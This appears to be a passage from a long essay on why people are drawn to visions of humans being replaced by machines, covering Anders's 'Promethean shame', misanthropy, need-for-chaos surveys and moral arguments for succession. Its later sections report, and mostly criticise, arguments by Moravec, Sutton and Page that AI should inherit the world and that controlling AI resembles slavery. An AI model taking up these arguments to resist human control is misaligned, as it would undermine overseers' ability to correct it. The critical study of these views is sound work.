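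Still, the story shows how envy of products can overlap with fear of death. Mind uploading, which Moravec proposed some thirty years later, would give this patient what he lacked, a spare copy of himself. Anders thought most people wanted only to stop being unique and perishable, not to exist in many copies. He thought they took so many photographs of themselves partly as a substitute.

### Remaking the body to suit the machine

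Someone who is ashamed of his body may try to improve it. Anders describes how researchers in what was then called "human engineering" trained people to work with new machines. They put a person in a pressure chamber, a freezing room or a centrifuge and found the most he could stand. They trained him until he was used to it, then raised the level and started again. Anders compares these ordeals to the rites by which some societies admit young people to adulthood, except that here the machines count as the adults.

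He calls the attitude behind this training "hybrid humility", using the German *hybrid* in its sense of "presumptuous". Redesigning the human body is presumptuous, but these people do it because they think so little of themselves.

This criticism does not apply to every kind of transhumanism. Anders says he has no objection to changing human nature as such, since nature changes species all the time, but he objects to people using machines as the model. A woman who wants to live to 150 so that she can know her great-grandchildren has chosen her own goal, but if she wants a faster memory because she can't keep up with her software, she is taking her goal from the software. Many people probably want both kinds of change, and the same implant might serve either purpose.

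### What people can make and what they can imagine

Promethean shame is part of a wider problem that Anders calls the Promethean gap, or gradient. Human abilities develop at different speeds, and the ability to make things is now far ahead of the others. He lists four gaps: between making and imagining, doing and feeling, knowledge and conscience, and machines and the human body.

Anders's main example is the hydrogen bomb. People can build one, but they can't adequately imagine what it would do. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) quotes him, in Müller's translation, as saying that people can bomb hundreds of thousands "but cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse". He also tells of an American bomber pilot who tried after the war to take in what he had done. The pilot could not, and fled to a monastery, where a year later he told the newspapers, "I still don't get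 it."

The shame comes from the gap between machines and the body. The other gaps may contribute to the attraction of obsolescence visions by making them less painful to think about. A man may grieve for months over a friend and then calmly discuss the replacement of eight billion people, because he can't feel a loss on that scale. Scheffler's thought experiments about human extinction rely on readers knowing roughly how they would react to it. If Anders is right, they may not know, and a reader who feels calm about extinction may not have accepted it. But this explains only why the visions don't repel people, so something else must attract them.

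### Taking the machine's side

Shame could be the source of that attraction. After Anders read out his diary, he also met the objection that industry had simply turned T. into a thing, like so many other modern people. Anders answers that T. is ashamed because he is *not* a thing. T. has "deserted" to the machines' camp, and he despises himself as he thinks the machines would if they could.

A person accepts that speed, precision and ease of repair are what count, then judges himself by this standard and finds that he fails. He can't fix this without ceasing to be human. He is miserable as long as he identifies with humans, but he can get some relief by identifying with the machines he admires. Anders opens the essay with verses in which the speaker tells the machines that he would no longer have to be ashamed if only he were one of them. In *The Promethean Gap*, Alberto Toscano finds the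 same mixture of abasement before the machine and desire to be like it in two artists with opposite politics, the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and the Soviet film-maker Dziga Vertov.

People can feel this shame without believing any forecast. The machines that embarrassed T. in 1942 were already in front of him, and he didn't have to believe that machines would ever think, feel or rule. A translator may be certain that software will never be conscious and still feel slow and error-prone when she watches it work, because she is comparing herself with what it already does.

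Philosophers might object that this isn't real shame, since people feel ashamed in front of someone and machines can't see. Anders considered this the strongest argument against him. He replied with the example of a man who is ashamed of his hunched back. The man knows it isn't his fault, but he shares the general view of how people ought to look, so he condemns himself. On this account, T. could likewise condemn himself without the machines noticing him. According to Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, Promethean shame is new in that a person can feel it with no human or god watching.

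The first step is the weakest, because people don't have to accept the machine's standard. Chess players have been losing to computers for decades, yet most still enjoy the game and measure themselves against other people. Even those who do feel ashamed may instead practise harder, avoid the machine or want to smash it. Anders does not explain why some people desert and others rebel.

Wishing to be a machine is also somewhat different from wanting machines to replace humanity. T. wants to join the machines, which is closer to the vision of merger. The modern Icarus comes nearer to replacement, since his wings would fly better without him. But someone who feels this way about himself would have to judge everyone else the same way before he could approve of a world without people, and his motive would then be closer to dislike of humanity as a whole.

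### Shame and resentment

Anders's main historical example concerns General Douglas MacArthur. As Anders tells it, MacArthur proposed measures early in the Korean War that could have started a third world war. The American authorities took the decision away from him and gave it to an "Electric Brain". They supplied it with economic data, it calculated that the war would be a loss, and MacArthur had to give way. Anders thought humanity had disgraced itself by asking a machine, even though the answer was fortunate. The machine could only handle quantities, so nobody could ask it whether the war would be just. MacArthur later became head of an office-machine company, which Anders interpreted as an attempt to take revenge by giving orders to machines.

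Anders concedes that this last part may be "philosophy fiction". The rest is doubtful too, because the end of MacArthur's career can be explained without a computer. President Truman dismissed him in 1951 after he publicly opposed Truman's policy.

The story suggests that shame and resentment can go together. In *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2019), the philosopher Babette Babich discusses "the Shame of Having Been Born" alongside Kurzweil and transhumanism. Resentment could connect this shame to transhumanism, if some transhumanists are angry that they were given, without being asked, a body that ages and dies. It would also explain why some of them write impatiently about flesh.

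However, a resentful person thinks he deserved better, while an ashamed person thinks he himself should have been better. Anders says that the modern Prometheus is unhappy because nobody made him, not indignant because God or nature did. MacArthur, who wants to master the machines, fits the resentful type. T., who lowers his eyes, fits the ashamed type, and he is the only one of the two who has sided with the machines.

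### Are people not proud of their machines?

Anders answers the most obvious objection, that people made these machines and should be proud of them, by saying that it depends on a misleading "we". By his reckoning, 99% of people had no part in inventing the machines around them. Factory workers helped make them, but each did such a small part of the work that the finished product bears no trace of any one worker. Everyone else encounters machines as goods in a shop, which mostly remind them of what they can't afford. Anders thought that someone seeing a computer at work for the first time would whisper "My God, what it can do!" rather than exclaim how clever "we" were to build it.

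The American writer Nicholas Carr has recently taken up this argument. According to Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame*, he thinks people have handed over so much design and manufacture to industrial technology that they can no longer take shared pride in the results.

But people often take pride in things they did not do. Football supporters say "we won", and millions of people who had never worked on a rocket were proud of the Moon landings. Skof (2011), in *Von der prometheischen Scham nach Günther Anders zur möglichen Emanzipation des Menschen*, gives a better counterexample: open-source software, which anyone may inspect and improve. He thinks it can make people feel that technology belongs to a community. Anders could reply that open-source programmers leave traces of themselves in the product, which is his condition for pride, but that reply doesn't work for the football supporters.

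### Watching an AI do it better

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how proud people are of work they do with a machine, and what happens when the machine then does it alone. The researchers recruited 1,025 Americans for three studies. In the first, 296 people each designed three simple computer games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. In the second, 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, did the same. The researchers also had an AI design games without human help. It wrote a single set of instructions for the same coding agent and, unlike the humans, could not test the game and revise it.

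Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version. In the first study they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the humans'. Professionals' games drew higher offers than amateurs' but lower offers than the AI's. The gap between the AI's and the humans' games did not detectably change when buyers were told who had designed a game.

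The designers had not expected this. Before they saw what the AI could do, amateurs predicted that its games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before they played its game. This does not fit T. very well, since people who already felt inferior to machines would hardly have expected to beat one. But the designers did accept the AI's superiority very quickly once they saw it.

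About 81% of them also said they were at least moderately proud of their game, and 42.5% said they were extremely proud, even though the AI had written all the code. This fits Anders's condition for pride, because their own ideas were visible in the result, but it counts against his belief that such pride is rare, at least for people who use machines to make things of their own.

Conlon and Schwardmann randomly chose two-thirds of the designers to watch the AI design a game, after designing either their first or second game themselves. The table shows how watching changed the designers' later work and their feelings about it.

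| Outcome | Change after watching the AI |
|---|---|
| Buyers' ratings of the designer's games | more fun, more creative and more polished |
| Pride in the game | fell by 0.14 standard deviations |
| Amount they would pay to put the game on a public website | fell by 0.13 standard deviations |
| Amount they would pay for a private link to the game | no significant change |
| Enjoyment of designing | no significant change |

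People became a little less proud of their games and less keen to show them in public, although the games had improved. How much they wanted to keep the games did not clearly change. These results would fit slight shame, but people may also have decided that a game was not worth showing once they knew a machine could make a better one. The falls in pride and in keenness to show the games were small and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

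Other researchers have measured the sense of threat more directly. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants considered receiving help from either ChatGPT or someone called Taylor, then rated statements, including one that the helper made them question their competence. A further study compared an AI that waited for a request, one that offered help, and one that drafted a presentation without being asked. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asked people to imagine checking a loan application with either an AI or a colleague, and measured how much this threatened their self-worth.

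Including a human helper, Taylor, is useful because being outdone by a colleague can hurt too. If people felt as threatened by Taylor as by ChatGPT, the cause would be ordinary rivalry, not anything special about machines. Even if ChatGPT threatened them more, that would show only that they doubted their competence. Anders makes the much stronger claim that people are ashamed of being born and want to be products, but for now this is a philosophical description. Researchers could test part of it by having people lose to an AI at something they care about and then judge Henry Willington, the scientist in the Helsinki studies who uploads himself. If Anders is right, people who have just lost should approve of Henry more than people who have not.

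### Machines or employers?

Many readers of the translation have treated it as a book about AI. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) considers its analysis of people's relation to technology more penetrating than anything now being written about AI. The philosopher Yuk Hui, in an endorsement on the bookseller Thalia's website, writes that Promethean shame is becoming "increasingly apparent" as people expect AI to surpass them. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* suggests that this shame may be why people wanted to build a thinking machine. That is possible, but curiosity, money and war are better-documented motives for building computers.

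The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) asks whether people still feel Promethean shame. Someone who has used a pocket calculator since childhood may see no more disgrace in losing to it at arithmetic than in losing a race to a car. If shame fades as people get used to a machine, it should be strongest for skills in which AI has only recently overtaken people, and among those who built their lives around those skills.

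Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, makes the most serious criticism. He admires Anders but objects that Anders blames machines for what capitalism does. Anders thought the problem affected all classes, and joked that nobody could tell a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Dawsey replies that this leaves out who owns the machines and who shapes them for profit.

His objection matters most for the first step towards siding with the machine, where a person accepts its standard. A call-centre worker may feel slow beside a chatbot because her manager compares their figures every week and will dismiss her if she falls behind. Her employer chose that standard, and she might stop feeling ashamed in a job where nobody counted her calls. T. had no manager with him at the exhibition, but he too may have learned at work that speed and precision mattered most.

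## Disappointment with humanity and the wish to start again

Anders's companion T. judged himself by the standard of machines and was ashamed. Other people judge humanity as a whole by moral standards and conclude that it has failed. They need not feel inferior to machines, but they may find it easier than T. would to see a world without people as an improvement.

This judgement is usually called misanthropy. In *Philosophical Misanthropy* (2020), the British philosopher Ian James Kidd uses the word for a moral condemnation of humanity as it has come to be, which need not involve hating anyone in particular. He describes misanthropes who attack humanity, withdraw from it, try to reform it or live quietly among its failings. Some visions of obsolescence add another response, which is to build something better and let it replace us.

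### Antihumanists and transhumanists

In The Atlantic's *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, the American critic Adam Kirsch compares two groups who welcome the end of human dominance. He calls one group Anthropocene antihumanists, after the proposed name for a geological age shaped by people. They are revolted by what people have done to nature, expect civilisation to destroy itself and think people should accept this as a just punishment. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* compares humanity to a climber on a crumbling ledge. The obvious choice is to climb back down, but this may go so much against human nature that people will never do it.

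In Kirsch's account, the ecological crisis is especially disturbing because much of the damage comes from things people consider good, such as prosperity, comfort and having children. People have always known that hatred and violence are dangerous, but becoming kinder to each other would not be enough to prevent this damage.

Transhumanists admire the science and technology that antihumanists deplore, but Kirsch argues that both groups imagine worlds from which people have disappeared, "and rightfully so". They disagree about whether a universe needs minds to be worthwhile. The philosopher David Benatar, one of Kirsch's antihumanists, sees nothing special about a world with "moral agents and rational deliberators". Transhumanists think a universe needs minds to have meaning, but not necessarily human minds. Disgust at people can therefore lead a transhumanist to hope for machine successors,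 while an antihumanist could be content with a world of forests.

Kirsch thinks both groups matter even if their predictions fail. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus says that some of his listeners will live to see him come as king. That did not happen in any straightforward sense, but Christianity still changed the world. Kirsch suggests that the groups' ideas appeal to people who trust science but also want an absolute moral purpose, which they find in the belief that humanity should sacrifice itself for something better. Doubters could feel this appeal too, since they can admire a sacrifice without expecting anyone to make it.

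Kirsch's comparison oversimplifies a little. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's hope that people will fill other worlds with "life and love and thought", but Ord wrote *The Precipice* to argue for protecting humanity from extinction. Many transhumanists also want a longer life for themselves, not a world without people. Kirsch relies mostly on books by a few thinkers, so he cannot show how many others feel the same way.

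*Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review in The New Atlantis, argues that Kirsch's humanism gives him so little to say against the antihumanists that he finally surrenders to them. If that is fair, it suggests that a vision can keep its hold on people who reject it when they dislike the conclusion but can't find the mistake in the argument.

### Dietrich's better robots

In *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011), the American philosopher Eric Dietrich turns disgust at people into an argument for building machines. He starts with how children become moral, learning first that other people have hopes and fears, and then that these matter just as their own do. Dietrich calls the second step the Copernican turn, because the child stops treating himself as the centre of the universe. Societies also make this turn, though slowly. He thinks people have a duty to keep improving, because they do horrible things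 to each other and to animals every day.

Dietrich doubts that humans can improve much further. Evolution favoured ancestors who preferred their own kin and group and took any chance to mate, and he traces child abuse by stepfathers, racism and rape to these tendencies. In *After the Humans are Gone*, he adds the harm humans do to other species. He cites Edward O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species could be extinct within a century, and concludes that "humans are asteroids".

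So far this is an argument for extinction, with or without machines. But Dietrich thinks art and science are worth keeping, so he wants people to build machines that have humanity's good qualities without its evolved faults, and then to let themselves die out. He expects such machines to be conscious, because he thinks people are themselves conscious machines. He also expects them to feel sympathy once they grasp that others matter, and to know slavery is wrong as soon as they consider it.

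Dietrich also considers the objection that these machines would be good but dull. They would never have taken the sun for a god, so they might feel no awe and make no art. He replies that they would be as baffled as people are by the old problems of philosophy, such as why anything is conscious, and so would have plenty to wonder at.

It is unclear how seriously he means this. He calls one part of the essay "A modest proposal", the usual title of Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire in which the Irish poor sell their babies as food. But he says that plain rationality leads to his conclusion, and he answers objections carefully. Like Butler, he lets readers enjoy the argument without committing themselves to it.

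His claim that evolution has fixed a moral limit is the weakest part of his argument. He mentions that whole societies accepted slavery 150 years ago and that every country has since outlawed it, although many people still practise it. Human genes hardly changed in that time, so laws and upbringing can evidently restrain even old tendencies. Many scientists also dispute the evolutionary explanation of rape that he relies on.

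It is also unclear why people should die out once the machines exist. Dietrich says the moral machines would not kill us. If they care about everyone who can suffer, they should care about us too, and might help us behave better.

On his blog, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. He predicts that engineers who try to teach ethics to machines will discover how shallow and inconsistent human ethics is, and that this will make people better at ethics, as teaching children does.

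### Machines that learn from people

Dietrich expected researchers to work out the algorithms of the human mind and leave out the parts that cause bad behaviour. Today's language models instead learn from vast amounts of human writing, some of it cruel or dishonest.

A machine that didn't evolve can still pick up human faults from what people write. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan examined a program that had learned associations between words from text on the web. It linked European American names with pleasant words more strongly than African American names, much as people do in psychological tests.

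Developers can train a model further to be honest and considerate, which may be easier than reforming people. But they have to decide what counts as good behaviour and check that the training has worked. A misanthrope who wants machine successors must therefore trust humans with an extremely difficult moral task. He should expect bad successors unless he thinks people are decent enough to manage it, which would be a reason to think better of them.

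He could reply that people often build things that surpass them. A mediocre chess player can write a program that beats her. But anyone can see who has won a game of chess, while people with poor moral judgement may not recognise a better morality.

Imagined machines may seem better than people simply because they do not exist yet and so have done nothing wrong, which makes it unfair to compare them with people, whose crimes are well known.

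### Wanting society to burn

Other people are disappointed with the society they live in rather than with the human species. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux have studied the "need for chaos", a wish for "a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures". They theorize that this need develops in people who crave status and feel that society denies it to them. Such people may think they would do better if the order collapsed.

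In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux report eight surveys of 10,921 Americans. They tested 11 statements on the first 1,004 people and kept seven for their scale. Two other research groups have published answers to the individual statements. In *Appendix for "Who knowingly shares false information online?"* (2023), Littrell, Klofstad and colleagues put six of them to 2,001 Americans. In *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (2026), Bertrams and Krispenz put all seven to 817 German speakers, who answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

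| Statement, in brief | Americans who agreed (Littrell and colleagues) | German speakers' average, 1 to 7 (Bertrams and Krispenz) |
|---|---|---|
| I fantasise about a natural disaster killing most people so that a small group can start again | 17% | 1.60 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 14% | 1.48 |
| I think of our political institutions and want to let them all burn | 21% | 1.83 |
| We can't fix our problems and need to tear things down and start over | 21% | 1.83 |
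| I need chaos around me because I get bored | 15% | 1.80 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 14% | 1.41 |
| I get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries | not asked | 1.45 |

The statement about a natural disaster comes closest to a vision of human obsolescence, but its survivors are people. Need for chaos is supposed to be a way of gaining status, and someone who hopes to rise after a collapse would gain nothing if machines took over, unless they expected to control the machines.

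Some people who want to tear things down do not want destruction for its own sake. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues sorted 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia by their answers to seven statements. One group, High Chaos, agreed with all seven and made up between 3% and 10% of each country's sample. Another group, the Rebuilders, made up between 8% and 13%. They leaned towards tearing down institutions but not towards destroying beautiful things. Even these people, who want to start again, slightly disagreed on average (3.48 out of 7) that they fantasise about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity.

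Need for chaos also differs from misanthropy. Bertrams and Krispenz asked participants about feelings such as hatred towards mankind, and found a correlation of 0.29 with need for chaos. Need for chaos correlated more strongly, at 0.48, with the belief that political violence can be justified.

### What it means to agree

Estimates of how many people want chaos range from 5% to 40%. *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, an early version of the research from 2018, gives a figure of up to 40%. In *Chaos Theory*, Darrach (2020) explains that 40% of respondents *did not disagree* with letting political and social institutions burn, which includes people with no opinion. Littrell and colleagues found that 21% agreed with a similar statement. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* gives about 15% for the United States, which matches the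 American Rebuilders and High Chaos groups combined, with High Chaos alone at 5%.

A figure as low as 5% could come largely from people who were joking or not paying attention. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a "lizardman constant", a fixed share of people who will say yes when a survey asks whether lizardmen run the Earth. *Too humble for words* doubts that the share is constant, since it probably depends on the people and the question. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged only 2.5% of its panel as mischievous, compared with 21% and 22% in earlier work on conspiracy beliefs.

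Arceneaux and colleagues found signs of careless answering in their data. Between 15% and 21% of each sample chose answers near the middle of the scale for every statement, and in the United States and Britain these people tended to admit that they don't take surveys seriously. The researchers mostly set these respondents aside.

The American High Chaos group also gave some odd answers. Compared with people low in need for chaos, they were more likely both to want all immigration stopped and to say that the death penalty is never justified. They also said they were more likely to work for a political party, join a lawful protest and join an illegal one. Some people may really combine these views and plans, but someone who agreed with every statement would give the same answers.

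Petersen and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding two statements in favour of order that chaos-seekers should disagree with, and the overall distribution of scores hardly changed. But Bertrams and Krispenz found that these statements were only slightly related to the other seven, so they may measure something else. Better evidence of sincerity comes from earlier research, cited by Bertrams and Krispenz, in which people's scores weeks or months apart correlated at about 0.7. Random answers would not be so stable, though a habit of agreeing with statements might be.

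Sincere people may also mean something milder than their words suggest. Ohio State University's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* describes a survey by a researcher, Ryan, who had an AI system ask people to explain their answers. Most who had seemed to support violence had misunderstood the questions. In HeraldNet, Ryan writes that almost 15% said political violence could sometimes be justified, but only about 3% were thinking of the United States today. Others were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance. Researchers could ask similar follow-up questions of people who say society should burn.

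People may also spread destructive ideas without believing them. When Petersen and colleagues asked participants why they would share hostile political rumours, those with a greater need for chaos were more likely to say they wanted to amuse friends or mobilise others against groups they disliked, and slightly less likely to say the rumour was close to the truth.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which people pass off talk of destroying humanity as a joke while a growing number mean it. One motive it lists, which the chaos surveys leave out, is a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans and is free of their flaws.

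### Escape from freedom

People who don't want to punish humanity or destroy society may still be tired of making decisions. The German-born psychoanalyst Erich Fromm wrote *Escape from Freedom* (1941) partly to explain why so many Germans had accepted Nazism. He distinguished between freedom *from* old restraints, such as lords and the Church, and freedom *to* live a life of one's own through love and work. He argued that modern people had gained the first without always gaining the second, which left many of them isolated, anxious and unsure what to do.

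Fromm thought they try to escape in several ways. Some submit to a powerful authority or try to dominate others. Some want to destroy a world that makes them feel powerless, much like the chaos-seekers. Most simply conform, until they want only what others expect them to want.

A machine ruler could attract someone who wants to submit. If its decisions are always right, its subjects never have to make hard choices or take the blame for bad ones. In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people end up praying to the Machine.

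Fromm was interpreting history and could not separate the fear of freedom from other reasons for supporting the Nazis, such as unemployment. People also hand over decisions for sensible reasons, as when a passenger lets the pilot fly the plane. To show that people are escaping from freedom, a researcher would have to find that they prefer a machine's decisions even when those are no better than their own.

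A related idea is that people would rather know the worst than keep wondering. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), Archy de Berker and colleagues tested how uncertainty affects stress. Their 45 volunteers guessed whether rocks in a computer game had snakes under them, and every snake brought a painful electric shock. Volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, and less stressed when a shock was almost certain. This fits Singler's suggestion that people may find a terrible future reassuring if they think they know it is coming. But an electric shock is brief, unlike the end of humanity, and someone who doubts the vision lacks that certainty.

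According to another theory, people who feel they have lost control look for a higher power that has it. In *God and the Government* (2008), Aaron Kay and colleagues reported that people who recalled an event they could not control believed more strongly in a God who controls things. Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in 2018 and did not find the effect.

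### Giving seats in parliament to a machine

The best-known polls on rule by AI come from the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid. In its 2019 survey of attitudes to technology, 25% of the Europeans polled favoured letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country.

In 2021 the centre asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of respondents in Britain and 60% in the United States were against it.

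The questions were different, so the apparent doubling in two years is not evidence of a trend. The later question combined two proposals, so someone who only wanted fewer politicians had to accept the AI as well. Oscar Jonsson, the centre's academic director, connected the result with declining faith in democracy, which would make it a case of disappointment with people, or at least with politicians. But the national totals don't show whether the people who distrusted politicians were the ones who chose the AI. An AI with seats in parliament would also still govern for human beings, which is far from replacing them.

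In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2022), Maria Molina and S. Shyam Sundar told 676 participants that humans, an AI or both had checked online posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Participants who were more distrustful of other people trusted the AI more. A low opinion of people can therefore go with a higher opinion of machines, at least for a limited task.

The Helsinki studies provide weaker evidence. Machiavellian people, who tend to think poorly of others, approved more of Henry Willington uploading himself. Bertrams and Krispenz found that such people also had a somewhat greater need for chaos (a correlation of 0.25). But approval of uploading and need for chaos could each be weakly related to Machiavellianism without being related to each other, and uploading one man is different from replacing everyone.

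No survey appears to have asked the same people both what they think of humanity and whether they would welcome machine successors. Researchers could start by changing the statement about the natural disaster so that machines, rather than a small group of people, start again. Misanthropes should prefer the new version, while people who want chaos in order to gain status should prefer the old one.

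## Moral arguments for giving way to machines

Dietrich wanted people to make way for machines because people behave so badly. Other successionists think machines should inherit the world even if people have done nothing wrong. They start from moral ideas most people already accept, such as that parents should be glad when their children surpass them, and try to show that these ideas apply to machines.

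Such arguments are conditional, so they can move people who doubt that suitable machines will ever exist. A woman looking at an empty pond can agree that she ought to jump in if a child were drowning there. She can also agree that people should step aside for conscious machines wiser and happier than themselves, while thinking that nobody will ever build one. In *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella interviews the British astronomer Martin Rees, who sees humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. The title is also conditional and leaves open whether machines will ever be conscious.

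The woman risks little by agreeing with the argument, because she expects never to have to act on it. So she may examine it less carefully than she would a plan to hand over power next year.

### Machines as children

In *Mind Children*, Moravec hoped people would take pride in intelligent machines "when they refer to themselves as our descendants". In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he advised people to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He expected humanity to have a comfortable old age first. He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that governments could tax automated companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth, which would "retire the entire human race".

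Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, makes the same comparison. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial, error and reward. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, four reasons why AI, or people augmented with it, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
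2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

This is a forecast, and Sutton said that it allows for bad outcomes as well as good ones. He then said that people can choose how to feel about it. They can regard AIs as "our offspring" and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as strangers and be horrified. He recommends pride. Combined with Moravec's advice, the moral argument runs:

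1. Good parents want their children to flourish, and do not cling to power when the children outgrow them.
2. Intelligent machines would be humanity's children, because people would have made them and taught them what they know.
3. People should therefore be glad when machines outgrow them, and let them inherit the world.

The argument rests on parental love, which almost everyone understands, so a reader can find it attractive without thinking Moravec's machines are possible. It also makes refusing to give way look mean, as if humanity were a father holding back a talented daughter.

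MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) objects that parents don't love their children on principle. The feeling is "messy, hormonal, and very much organic", and people have a similar impulse to care for things that look and act like them. If so, people's affection for a machine might depend more on its appearance than on whether it deserved to inherit anything. A successionist could answer that adoptive parents love children they did not conceive.

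A harder problem for the argument is that people already have children. Moravec and Sutton treat humanity as a single parent with a single heir, but parents who leave the world to machines disinherit their own children. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where, as one guest remembered it, the host marvelled that his generation was the last that would need to have children biologically, because people could upload themselves instead. Uploading would avoid disinheriting children only if people stopped having them.

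Patel also doubted that kinship was much of a reason to hand over power. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand power to a generation that would turn out like them. Parents try to teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and he thought people should do the same with AI. Musk, who opposes succession, made a similar comparison in court. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he likened AI to a "very smart child" whose parents can't control it once it grows up but can raise it with good values.

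Sutton replied by asking whether there are any universal values. He added that humanity's record is poor and that people should not feel entitled to keep things as they like them just because they were here first. But parents teach honesty without agreeing on a complete moral theory. Sutton also said that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring, which weakens his argument further. If so, people who choose not to are making no mistake and have no parental duty to hand anything over.

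### Preferring humans as a prejudice

At a party in California's Napa Valley in July 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk about AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was listening, recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and said that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and didn't try to "stop or enslave them". Musk kept asking why he was so sure that such minds wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some forms of life as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

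Sources disagree about when Musk and Page argued, but the evidence for 2015 is strongest. Tegmark, who was there, gives the date as 18 July 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), which draws on conversations with two of the guests, also places the argument in July 2015, at a party for Musk's 44th birthday. Musk gave the same year when he testified in April 2026, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* gives 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, according to *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023). That may have been an earlier argument, since Musk and Page were close friends who often talked about AI late at night.

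Musk's version of what Page said is harsher than Tegmark's. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as testifying that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Tegmark reports no such remark. Musk was suing OpenAI and told the court that the company existed because of Page's insult, so he had a motive to make Page sound reckless. The jury sided with OpenAI, but its verdict does not show whether Musk remembered the conversation correctly. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

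Tegmark's account suggests this argument:

1. It is wrong to treat someone as inferior because of a feature that has no moral importance, such as skin colour.
2. Whether a mind is made of carbon or silicon has no moral importance.
3. It is therefore wrong to treat digital minds as inferior because they are made of silicon.

The argument is modeled on anti-racism. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 to compare the mistreatment of animals with racism, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Sutton goes further and compares controlling AI with slavery. At a University of Toronto event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

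Someone who thinks machines will never have minds can accept all of this, since accepting it commits her only to not being a bigot if they did. Rejecting it may make her uncomfortable, because racists also used to deny that the people they mistreated had feelings like their own.

However, this conclusion is much weaker than the one Page wanted. If silicon and human minds matter equally, it is as wrong for machines to wipe out people as it is for people to enslave machines. Opposing racism does not require any race to die out. To argue for replacement, Page needs a further claim that is close to the opposite of equal treatment. Metz and colleagues attribute to him the view that many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources and the best will win.

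Page also told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a distraction. But his charge of prejudice depends on the answer, because if a machine feels nothing and nothing can go well or badly for it, switching it off does it no injustice.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether putting humans first is comparable to racism in "The Human Prejudice", an essay in his posthumous collection *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2006). He observed that racists seldom give "he is white" as a sufficient reason for anything. They usually claim, falsely, that other races are less intelligent or less honest. But people openly give "she is a human being" as a reason for helping a stranger, and they do not need a false claim to support it. Williams also denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be more or less important than anything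 else. People can put humans first because humans are important to them, without claiming that humans are important to the universe.

Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide, for good reasons, to take charge of the Earth or even remove its people. Some humans might want to weigh the aliens' case impartially, but Williams thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?"

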